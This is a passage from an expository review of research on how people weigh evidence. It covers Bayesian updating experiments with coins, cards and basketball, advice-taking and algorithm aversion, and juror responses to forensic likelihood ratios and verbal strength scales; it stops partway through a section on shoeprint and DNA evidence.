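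Two other experiments in the draft concern different parts of Bayes' rule. In one, 50 students judged the probability that a coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. The alternative type landed heads 50% of the time in one pair of coins and 25% in the other. Nine heads in 12 spins give a likelihood ratio of 2.6 for the first pair and about 400 for the second, so the correct answers are 72% and 99.8%. The median answers were 75% and 80%. The students considered how well the results fitted a 60% coin but barely considered how badly they fitted the alternative. An investigator would make the same mistake if she judged a flagged claim by how often the tool flags fraudulent claims, without considering how often it flags honest ones.

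In the other experiment, 40 students also learned how common each type of coin was. When 90% of the coins favoured heads and a sample contained 5 heads and 5 tails, the correct answer was still 90%, because the sample favoured neither side. The median answer was 60%. Psychologists use the term base-rate neglect for this failure to give the prior its full weight.

### Very weak evidence

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people overwhelmingly infer too little from evidence, a bias known as conservatism, even when samples are small. But Augenblick and colleagues noticed that these experiments had left out weak evidence. In every experiment where participants saw a single draw from one of two mirror-image sources, the draw pointed to the right source at least three times in five. Economists call this proportion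 the diagnosticity of the evidence, and 3/5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

They therefore ran a similar experiment in 2021 with a much wider range. The 500 participants, recruited online, learned about two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it had picked each deck. The likelihood ratio of a card ranged from about 1.02 to about 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to calculate. Each person answered 12 questions, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $100 bonus if the researchers drew their name.

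Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and on average they moved further for stronger cards, but not by enough. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They over-inferred only at diagnosticities below 0.6, which earlier experiments had not covered. At 2/3 and above, they under-inferred by about as much as in earlier studies.

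Augenblick and colleagues doubt that rounding explains these results, because they found similar ones in a later experiment with a prior of one in three. Rounding could matter when the correct answer is 50.5%, since someone who prefers whole numbers may say 51%, which doubles the apparent strength of the card. People also seemed willing to leave their answer unchanged. When the two decks were identical, 96% of participants said exactly 50%.

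### The shrinkage model

Augenblick and colleagues explain these results with the model mentioned earlier, in which people adjust a rough estimate of strength towards a typical value. Let S be the true strength of the evidence, measured in natural logarithms. A person's estimate of S is right on average but noisy, for example because the arithmetic is hard.

How far they adjust depends on the noise. If true strengths and estimates both follow log-normal distributions, the best judgement is a weighted average on the logarithmic scale. The weight on the person's own estimate is

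β = variance of log true strength / (variance of log true strength + variance of the noise)

With no noise, β is 1 and the person makes no adjustment. With a great deal of noise, β is close to 0 and they treat all evidence as about equally strong, like the investigator who says 69% for every flag. Averaged over the noise, the strength they perceive is

perceived strength = k × S^β

where k depends on the typical strength and on the noise. Because β is below 1, perceived strength grows more slowly than true strength in proportional terms. The two are equal at a switching point S*, where

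k × S*^β = S*

Dividing both sides by S*^β gives k = S*^(1−β), and therefore

S* = k^(1/(1−β))

The person over-infers from evidence weaker than the switching point S* and under-infers from stronger evidence. In the card experiment, the estimates were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β, so S* is 0.88^(1/0.24), or about 0.59. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.8, or a card that points to the right deck 64% of the time.

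On the fitted curve, participants treat a card of strength 0.02 as if its strength were 0.045, and a card of strength 3 as if its strength were 2.03. The error for weak cards is large in proportion but small in percentage points. From a prior of 50%, over-inference never exceeds about 1.5 points on this curve, while under-inference reaches about 7.

Evidence that seems weak in everyday terms may also be well above the switching point. The insurance tool's weak flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the investigator followed the card curve, she would under-weight this flag, treating it as a ratio of about 3 and saying 26% when she should say 31%. The strong flag's ratio of 100 is outside the range of the experiment, but if the curve is extended, she would under-weight this flag too, saying 65% when she should say 92%.

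The model predicts that people with noisier estimates will show the pattern more clearly. As predicted, it was stronger in the early rounds, among participants whose answers were less consistent, and among those who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking.

### Other priors, and a basketball game

With two equally likely decks, base-rate neglect has no effect, because the prior favours neither side. In 2024 Augenblick and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 500 people and varied the number of decks, so that the green deck had a prior of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The same pattern appeared, with a β of 0.61 and a switching point at a diagnosticity of 0.68. People neglected the prior slightly, but correcting for this made little difference. Participants who said they were less certain of their answers tended to show the pattern more strongly, but the link fell just short of conventional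 statistical significance.

Card tasks resemble a mathematics exam, so the researchers also tested 500 American basketball fans. Each fan read about a game with 2 minutes and 40 seconds left in one of its four quarters, and learned the leading team's probability of winning. They then read whether the team with the ball had scored or missed, and gave a new probability. They did this for four possessions in each quarter. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than the same basket early on. The researchers estimated how much stronger using a public calculator based on past games.

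Fans gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and events in the fourth less than two-thirds of it. They switched from over- to under-inference around the third quarter. The estimates were 0.40 for k and 0.41 for β, so fans were even less sensitive to strength than the card players. This experiment is closer to ordinary life because nobody told the fans how strong each event was. However, the standard used to judge their answers is an estimate, although the researchers got very similar figures from calculators they built themselves.

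The estimated switching point is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for basketball, compared with 1.8 for the cards. This fits the model, in which people adjust towards the strength they consider typical in that setting. But it also means that researchers cannot use the cards' switching point to predict whether a doctor or a juror will over-weight a particular finding.

### Betting and options markets

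Augenblick and colleagues also examined market prices to see whether the pattern appears when people have a lot of money at stake. They used more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and about two decades of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option's price depends on where the index might be on a fixed date, so a set of option prices implies a probability for each range of index values.

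Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in a match or a market, so the researchers compared two other quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is p(1−p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the outcome is certain. If people update correctly, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty on average, whatever evidence arrives.

For example, suppose a team has a 50% chance of winning, news arrives that should move that chance to 75% or 25%, and then the match ends. Uncertainty falls by 0.25 in total. If the market moves to the correct probability after the news, expected movement is also 0.25. If it overreacts and moves to 80% or 20%, expected movement is 0.28. If it underreacts and moves only to 70% or 30%, expected movement is 0.23.

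The researchers used the time left as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence, because news is usually weak evidence about an outcome that is months away and much stronger evidence about one that is due tomorrow. In all five sports they studied, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty early in matches and fell below it later. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans had switched. In the options market, prices moved too much until about 10 days before the options expired.

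The market results are consistent with the experiments but cannot establish the cause. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, although adjusting the options data for risk hardly changed the results.

### Rival explanations

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have a related theory called cognitive uncertainty. As Augenblick and colleagues describe it, people who are unsure how to process new information stay closer to their prior, so on average they infer too little. Both theories predict under-inference from strong evidence, but they differ when the evidence is very weak. Suppose a card should move someone from 50% to 52.5%. Someone who stays close to the prior will end up below 52.5%, while someone who treats the card as closer to typical strength will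 end up above it. The fitted curve for the card experiment gives 53.8%, which favours the shrinkage model. Enke and Graeber's experiments did not include evidence this weak.

Both theories may be right in different circumstances. When Augenblick and colleagues extended their model to people who cannot tell which way the evidence points, it also generally predicted under-inference. An experiment could test this by keeping the strength of weak evidence constant and making its direction less clear. The cognitive uncertainty theory predicts under-inference throughout, whereas the shrinkage model predicts that over-inference will change to under-inference as the direction becomes less clear.

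Limited attention is another possible explanation. The strength of evidence often depends on several features. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) propose that people begin with an expectation from experience and adjust it only partly, depending on how much attention they pay to each feature. If people neglect one feature, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the shrinkage model. But if they neglect several, insensitivity to one can make them too sensitive to another, and they may overreact to both weak and strong evidence. Bastianello and Imas report support for this from a series of experiments.

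Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment shows how this could happen. With three spins, the students overreacted to two heads and a tail (63% when the correct answer was 60%) and to three heads (85% instead of 77%). With 17 spins, they underreacted at every strength. No single switching point can describe both sets of answers, because the students gave very different answers to evidence of equal strength.

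Augenblick and colleagues' model can partly account for this. In one version, strength is an average of several features and each person notices only some of them. Someone who notices three features out of four has a β of 0.75. If everyone overlooks the same feature, they all misjudge a given piece of evidence in the same way, and the predicted pattern holds only on average across evidence of equal strength. Changing one feature at a time would therefore be a better test than changing overall strength. If people over-weight strong evidence whenever a neglected feature is unfavourable, as the students did with small samples, a theory with a single switching point is too simple.

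### Combining two positive tests

Many people who have to combine two findings don't know whether to raise or lower their estimate, though the shrinkage model assumes that they do. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have, and two independent tests for it. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. They ask how likely a newborn who tests positive on both is to have the trait.

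The probability of the trait given both test results is 98.3%. Each test's percentage already includes the 1% prior, so the evidence behind it is much stronger than it looks. Test A raises the odds from 1:99 to 7:3, which takes a likelihood ratio of 231. Test B raises them from 1:99 to 1:4, which takes a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of about 58:1. Both results are strong evidence on the log-odds scale, although Piccione and Rubinstein call them weak signals and test B alone leaves the trait unlikely.

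Their survey of students at New York University and the University of East Anglia described the trait as affecting "a very small proportion" of newborns, so any answer above about 91% was reasonable. Only 3% of the 93 people who saw this version of the question gave such an answer. Another 20% averaged the two figures to get 45%, 14% gave the higher figure of 70%, and 14% multiplied them to get 14%. About one in five gave an answer above 70%, and so recognised that the second positive result should add to the first.

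Someone who averages would say 70% after test A, then drop to 45% after a further positive result, when their estimate should rise. The same rule could mislead a jury. In an example from the paper, a juror starts with a 10% probability of guilt, and two independent pieces of evidence would each raise it to 50%. Together they should raise it to 90%, but a juror who averages stays at 50%. A later section describes mock jurors who treat weak evidence of guilt as a reason to doubt that the defendant is guilty.

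Piccione and Rubinstein asked other students the question with a 20% base rate. Test B then adds nothing, because 20% of all newborns have the trait, and the correct answer is 70%. This time 17% gave it, but they may have just picked the higher figure. The students earned nothing for accuracy, and the researchers don't claim that the percentages would hold for other groups. But the survey does show that many people treat a stated probability as if it were the evidence. A person who receives probabilities from two experts or two AI systems could easily make the same mistake.

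### What coins and cards leave out

In most of these tasks, participants have all the information they need and don't have to judge whether it can be trusted. The basketball fans, who had to judge the strength of each event from experience, were less sensitive to that strength than the card players were. The card experiments may therefore make people look better at weighing evidence than they are in ordinary life, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

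People outside the laboratory also choose which evidence to look for. In an additional part of the 2021 card experiment, participants could pay to see cards. They bought too many cards that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence, given how much each could improve their answers. Augenblick and colleagues call this result suggestive, and wonder whether a similar tendency helps explain the popularity of low-quality news.

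Above all, people who get real advice are rarely told how strong it is as evidence. A participant who sees a spade can calculate its likelihood ratio from the contents of the two decks, but a patient who hears "the scan looks suspicious" has no such figures. A later section covers what people do when they have to guess how reliable a source is.

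## Experiments on taking advice from people and algorithms

Participants in advice experiments have less information than the card players did. They see an estimate from another person or an algorithm, perhaps with a short description of the source, and have to guess how accurate it is. Most of these experiments follow the procedure described earlier (first estimate, advice, final estimate), which psychologists call the judge–advisor design. In a typical experiment from 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. The students earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average.

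### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey et al., 2023) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the experimenters' description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

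People therefore give good advisers more weight than poor ones, but only by 16 percentage points. The difference may be smaller, because journals tend to publish striking results. When Bailey and colleagues adjusted for studies that might be missing, the three figures fell to 29%, 36% and 41%, although a separate test found no significant publication bias within any of the three groups.

These figures concern how good the adviser seemed, which may differ from how good the advice was. The researchers could establish the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of their main model. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports that participants in earlier experiments could tell very good advice from very bad advice without any information about its quality, probably because bad advice looked implausible. In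 the paper's own experiments, seeing advisers' estimates also improved people's first estimates on later questions, particularly if the advisers were accurate, but the weight of advice does not measure this benefit.

### The best weights for good and poor advisers

Bailey and colleagues compare their averages with 50%, the best weight for an equally accurate adviser. The earlier formula for the best weight covers other advisers too, but only if the two parties' errors are independent. If the errors correlate, it becomes

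best weight = (p² − r × p × a) / (p² + a² − 2 × r × p × a)

where p and a are the standard deviations of the participant's and the adviser's errors, and r is the correlation between those errors.

| Adviser's errors compared with the participant's | Best weight if errors are independent | Best weight if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as large | 69% | 86% |
| Equally large | 50% | 50% |
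| One and a half times as large | 31% | 14% |

If errors are independent, the ideal weight is 48% for an adviser whose errors are 4% larger than the participant's own, and 32% for one whose errors are 46% larger. So on average, people treated even high-quality advisers as slightly less accurate than themselves. If the real advisers differed as much as those in the table, participants gave the poor ones about the right weight and the good ones far too little. If advisers and participants shared errors, the ideal weights for good and poor advisers would differ even more, because a weaker adviser who repeats many of the participant's mistakes adds little information.

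The meta-analysis cannot show how much the advisers differed. Its "high quality" group includes both individual experts and averages of several people's estimates, and participants cannot tell from a label such as "expert" how large an adviser's errors are. The spread looks too narrow, but nobody can calculate by how much from the meta-analysis's averages. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (2023) lists better benchmarks among the field's main needs.

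Advice from groups allows a clearer test. If four people are each as accurate as the participant, all five estimates deserve equal weight, so the average of the four should get 80% of the weight. The average of nine such people should get 90%. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes (2009) found that people rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. They also gave groups more weight than individuals, but did not increase that weight enough as the groups grew.

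People also give some weight to advice that deserves none. In four experiments, participants moved towards estimates that the experimenters had described as useless, apparently because the numbers anchored them. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found in 1997 that even experienced participants partly followed novices, and suggested that people are reluctant to reject help. Overall, as in the card experiments, people give too much weight to the weakest evidence and too little to the strongest. The causes may differ, though, because politeness could not have affected how people interpreted playing cards.

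### Why people favour their own estimates

Psychologists use the term "egocentric discounting" for the tendency to give one's own estimate too much weight relative to an adviser's. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. Another is that people believe they are better judges than others.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested both explanations and found that neither adequately accounted for the effect. They compared people revising their own estimate after seeing someone else's with people combining the estimates of others, and gave both groups the same feedback about the estimates' past accuracy. Most people evidently know how to average, since those combining others' estimates tended to do so, but those revising their own often ignored the advice.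 Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, also regard a person's own opinion as a main obstacle, and propose that decision-makers could do better by suspending their own judgement until they have seen what others think.

Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Doubt about the AI played a smaller part. If this is right, telling people that an AI is accurate addresses the smaller of the two causes.

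Pride and envy may also lead people to ignore good advice. In an experiment with 1,500 people, reported in *When Good Advice is Ignored* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018), about a quarter ignored advice that would have improved their chance of winning a bonus. Participants followed good advice less often when the adviser was relatively well paid and when the task depended on skill instead of luck, although neither the adviser's pay nor a participant's pride in their own skill changes the value of the advice.

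### Choosing instead of blending

People often keep their first estimate or switch to the adviser's, so the weights they give advice tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. An average of 37% therefore doesn't mean that most people move about a third of the way towards the advice.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model this as two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only someone who compromises goes on to decide how much weight to give it. The average is therefore

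average weight = share adopted + share compromised × average weight when compromising

Suppose that people decline advice 30% of the time, adopt it 5% of the time and otherwise average it with their own estimate. Their average weight on advice is 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 37.5%. They treat the adviser as an equal whenever they compromise, but the average alone would suggest a mild preference for their own estimate on every question. If a better adviser reduces refusals to 10% and the extra cases all become compromises, the average rises to 47.5%, even though people who were already compromising give the advice no more weight than before. This increase is about the same as the difference between neutral and high-quality advisers in the meta-analysis.

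The distinction also matters for accuracy. Suppose a participant and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Giving the advice a weight of 37% on every question reduces the participant's typical error by 27%, almost as much as the 29% reduction from a weight of 50%. Someone who adopts the advice on 37% of questions and ignores it on the rest has the same average weight but gains nothing, unless they can tell which estimate is better. Even a person who reliably knows whether they or the adviser is more accurate will usually do better by averaging. With independent errors, using only the more accurate person's estimates beats an equal-weight average only if the other person's errors are more than about 1.7 times as large.

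*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, presented by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues at a conference in 2026, re-analyses 49 studies with more than 100,000 observations and separates the two steps. Overall, people most often compromised, and they adopted advice completely relatively rarely. But responses varied greatly between studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A single figure for the weight people give advice therefore combines these responses in proportions that vary between experiments.

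Different factors can influence whether people use advice and how much weight they give it when they do. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) asked people to estimate distances between European capitals and varied how far the advice was from their first answer. People gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data, they found that people often declined advice that was close, perhaps because accepting it would have changed so little. The general preference for one's own estimate, known as egocentric discounting, came mainly from how people weighted the advice when they compromised, rather than from refusals.

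### Confident advisers

When people have no description of an adviser, they can use the adviser's confidence as a guide. According to the confidence heuristic, people express more confidence when they have better information, which makes them more persuasive. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both parts of this idea together in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*.

In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture like those police make from a witness's description. Partners could talk but not show each other their pictures. On the main trials, one partner's picture closely resembled the suspect and the other's did not strongly resemble anyone. Both partners earned money for good decisions, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. The results supported the heuristic, and the effect was much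 larger in a second experiment with geometric shapes. In a third, the heuristic worked about as well through instant messages as face to face, which suggests that it depends more on words than on gestures or tone of voice. The partner with strong evidence typically suggested an answer first, which may itself have been persuasive.

The heuristic works when the two people want the same outcome and people are more confident when they know more. It should fail with a used-car dealer, who may know a lot about the car but gains from sounding confident whatever its condition. It is most useful when people cannot easily explain their reasons, as when they judge whether two faces look alike. When they can explain them, a good argument may persuade a listener even if the speaker sounds hesitant.

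Even honest confidence can be a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Pulford and colleagues first tested their pictures on 32 people who worked without a partner. With strong evidence, they chose the right face 73% of the time, and their confidence averaged about 64%. With weak evidence, they were right only 7% of the time, but their confidence still averaged about 37%, a much smaller drop than the one in accuracy. A listener who took their confidence literally would know which partner to follow, but would greatly overestimate how often the one with weak evidence was right.

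Listeners generally assume that a confident adviser is accurate until they learn otherwise. Pulford and colleagues describe earlier research in which people choosing stocks preferred overconfident financial advisers, but those advisers could become less persuasive when feedback exposed their overconfidence. In other experiments, people also lost credibility when feedback showed that their confidence did not match their accuracy.

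Trusting an overconfident adviser less is reasonable, but the right response is to reinterpret their confidence. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions on which the listener has no view, and is right only 70% of the time when they claim to be 95% sure. The listener should treat "95%" as 70%, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the advice from 19 to about 2.3. If the same adviser is right 55% of the time when they claim to be 75% sure, a listener who ignored them would lose information, because the adviser is still right more often when they sound surer. If advisers become less persuasive after feedback, that shows that people react to poor calibration, but not that they correct for it by the right amount.

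### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the research on algorithmic advice has asked whether people prefer it to human advice. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the alternative is worse. It is sensible to trust a source less after it errs, but not to abandon it for a worse one. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

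Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite preference in six experiments, where lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Himmelstein and Budescu later applied their two-step model to these data and found that participants were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright, but those who compromised did not give it noticeably more weight than human advice.

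*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, attributes the conflict to how people see the task. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. On this account, the same person might accept an algorithm's estimate of a distance but object to an algorithm choosing their medical treatment.

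The two conditions explain the average direction better than they predict any single result. After removing outliers, the researchers estimated that 80% of comparable new studies in the conditions most favourable to AI would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a slight preference for humans even there. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* covers articles from 2000 to 2022. If the preference depends on how capable people think AI is, it may have changed since then.

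A preference for or against algorithms doesn't show whether people can tell a good algorithm from a bad one. Someone who gives every algorithm's advice a weight of 60% and every human adviser's a weight of 40% prefers algorithms but is not sensitive to the quality of the advice. An experiment can detect the preference by changing only the label on a piece of advice, but to measure sensitivity to quality, researchers must also vary the source's accuracy.

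Himmelstein and Budescu reported in 2023 that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Logg and Schlund argued in 2024 that the findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation can be reconciled by separating hypothetical questions from real judgements.

### A constant weight for the algorithm

People need to vary the weight they give an algorithm's predictions, even if they know exactly how accurate it is on average, because they sometimes have information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people instead tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weight every time, which the researchers call naïve advice-weighting.

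For example, suppose an algorithm uses past sales to predict that a shop will sell 100 units of a product next week. The manager tends to overestimate ordinary demand and would have predicted 120. In another week, the algorithm again predicts 100, but the manager knows that a local festival will add 40 sales, so she adds 40 to her usual 120 and predicts 160. If the algorithm is right about ordinary demand, the best forecasts are 100 for the ordinary week and 140 for the festival week. If the manager gives the algorithm a weight of 50% in both weeks, she will predict 110 and 130. Her average weight doesn't show that she followed the algorithm too little in the ordinary week and too much in the festival week, when she had information the algorithm lacked.

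Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As expected, participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. A manager who knows that the algorithm has no information about festivals can see what she needs to add, and when her own reasons repeat information the algorithm already uses. In a third experiment, the researchers discouraged participants from averaging the two predictions and had them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's figure. This reduced error by 34%.

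In the shop example, the manager starts from 100 and adds 40 for the festival. She no longer needs to make a full forecast herself, so her tendency to overestimate ordinary demand does no harm. But the method relies on the algorithm handling its own information well. If it consistently misjudged ordinary demand, a manager who adjusted only for festivals would keep that error.

### Advice on a television game show

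Most judge–advisor experiments involve students, small payments and anonymous advisers, so people might behave differently when more is at stake. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, studied five seasons of the Norwegian game show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). Contestants estimated odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and tried to get closer to the truth than the average viewer. They could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. They could ask for advice three times in a game, once each from friends or family, celebrities in the studio, and viewers in their home town, whose estimates the show averaged.

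Egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion, is not universal. In Løhre and Halkjelsvik's study, 49 contestants gave the advice they received an average weight of 58%, well above the laboratory average. They rejected it completely 12% of the time and adopted it completely 22% of the time. In the laboratory studies used for comparison, participants rejected advice 25% to 60% of the time and adopted it 2% to 13% of the time.

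Money alone probably does not explain the difference. In the final round, where the average prize was about a month's salary, contestants with more at stake weighted advice no more heavily than those with less. Contestants were also on television, often face to face with their advisers, and answering questions on which nobody was an expert. Because the researchers only observed the show, they cannot separate these influences.

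Contestants gave similar weight to friends, celebrities and the home-town average, with average weights between 53% and 63% and no statistically significant differences. All three sources were about as accurate as the contestants themselves, even though the home-town average usually drew on hundreds or thousands of people. Because there was no real difference in quality between the sources, the result cannot show whether contestants were sensitive to such differences.

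The advice hardly helped the contestants, and using it differently would have changed little. Their final estimates missed by an average of 22% of the answer scale. They would also have missed by 22% if they had ignored all the advice or adopted all of it, and by 21% if they had always averaged. In about 80% of cases, the contestant and the adviser had both guessed too high or both too low, so averaging could cancel out little of the error. The 50% benchmark assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the contestant's, and on this show they rarely were.

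## Experiments on how forensic and medical findings are presented

People who take advice usually have to guess how good the adviser is. But forensic scientists often tell a court how strong their evidence is, and medical researchers have measured the error rates of many tests. Experimenters can therefore present the same finding in different words, numbers or pictures and check whether people give it the weight it deserves.

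The choice of format matters in real trials. The blog post *if shoe fits you must not calculate it* (2012) describes R v T, an English criminal case in which a footwear examiner compared marks with the defendant's Nike trainers. He estimated that the marks were about 100 times more probable if those trainers had made them than if other shoes had. He left this number out of his three reports and his testimony, and told the court that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that the trainers made the marks. He took the word "moderate" from a table that he also didn't mention, in which it covered likelihood ratios from 10 to 100. If a juror initially thought there was a 10% chance that the trainers made the marks, a ratio of 10 would raise it to 53% and a ratio of 100 would raise it to 92%.

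### One shoeprint in four formats

An expert could report a shoeprint with a likelihood ratio of 100 in any of these ways:

| Format | What the court receives |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | The marks are 100 times more probable if the defendant's shoe made them than if another shoe did. |
| Random-match probability | One in 100 randomly chosen shoes would leave matching marks. |
| Verbal strength of support | The marks give moderately strong support to the view that the defendant's shoe made them. |
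| Position on a line | A cross halfway between "neutral" and the end of the line that favours the defendant's shoe |

The line in the last row shows ratios from 1/10,000 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so 100 falls halfway between its midpoint and its right end.

The first two formats are equivalent only if the defendant's shoe would certainly leave matching marks. If wear and smudging mean it would do so only half the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 50, although one shoe in 100 would still match by chance. Morrison and colleagues therefore accept random-match probabilities for straightforward DNA profiles but not for most other forensic evidence.

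For the verbal format, experts choose a phrase from a scale. The reviewers give this example, which they adapted from European guidance:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for one hypothesis over the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | None for either |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

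A ratio of 99 is "moderate" and a ratio of 100 is "moderately strong", although they differ by less than 0.05 decibans. Ratios of 10,000 and 999,999 are both "very strong", but from prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the first leads to a probability of 50% and the second to 99%.

The words also mean different things to different groups of experts. On one scale that statisticians use for a related measure, ratios from 30 to 100 count as "very strong evidence", according to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* The same range is "moderate" on the forensic scale. But the article's main concern is that forensic labels overstate the evidence, because the ratios it measured for facial identification were modest compared with the phrases examiners use. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern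 about firearms examiners. A juror can therefore interpret a phrase exactly as the scale defines it and still over-weight the evidence.

In *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales prefers that experts calculate a likelihood ratio when they have enough data. With limited data, they should give an order of magnitude and a phrase. If they have only their own experience, they should use words and say that they are relying on experience. The Regulator also calls it illogical to convert a phrase back into a number. This protects jurors from false precision, but those who hear only a phrase have no number to use in Bayes' rule. Morrison and colleagues think the phrases have no meaning apart from the numbers on the scale, and advise against testing phrases without numbers in future experiments.

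Numbers based on experience can also be inaccurate. In one study the reviewers cite, handwriting examiners estimated how common particular features were and were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

### The weak evidence effect

In the first of two experiments in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013), 494 people read a summary of a larceny trial. An expert gave evidence against the defendant with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000. Some participants saw the number, and others saw the corresponding phrase ("weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong" support).

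Perkins explains in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* that participants who saw the number 4.5 became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, as they should, while those who read "weak or limited" became less inclined. The researchers call this second response the weak evidence effect. Moving in the wrong direction is worse than giving the evidence too little weight, because a juror who ignored the expert completely would have been closer to the right answer.

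In 2014 the same team tested 404 people with a burglary case and added two more formats. One was the line. The other gave the phrase together with the whole verbal scale and its numerical bands. Morrison and colleagues report how many participants moved in the wrong direction after weak evidence of guilt:

| Format | Share who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Position on a line | 38% |
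| Phrase with the whole scale | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio | 13% |

Some of these people may not have been paying attention. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, found that 9.9% of participants thought a defendant less likely to be guilty after evidence with a ratio of 100, although nobody had described that evidence as weak. The 13% for numbers is close to this rate, so the number may have misled very few people, whereas the 64% for the phrase alone is far higher.

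In the second experiment in 2013, some of the 411 participants read expert evidence in the defendant's favour. Weak evidence of innocence did not make them think the defendant guiltier, so the effect appeared only for evidence of guilt. Martire and colleagues think this fits the explanation that jurors expect a prosecution expert to have strong evidence and count weak evidence against the prosecution. It fits less well with the explanation for the election experiment described earlier, that a weak reason crowds out better ones, because a weak reason to think someone innocent should do that too.

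Such an expectation can be reasonable. If jurors believe that the laboratory finds only weak evidence against 10% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones, they should treat a weak finding as a sign of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. But an expert who reports a ratio of 4.5 has already compared how probable the finding is if the suspect is guilty and if the suspect is innocent, and concluded that it supports guilt. The phrase "weak or limited support" was meant to convey the same thing, but jurors can easily take it as criticism of the prosecution's case.

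### Shoeprints and DNA

Thompson and Newman tested whether people respond to how evidence is presented or to what kind of evidence it is. They recruited 541 American adults online and gave them a sexual assault case with weak evidence against the defendant. He had been near the scene but didn't match the victim's description and had a plausible alibi. Participants first read that a forensic comparison had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty. They then had to suppose that the comparison had produced a match.

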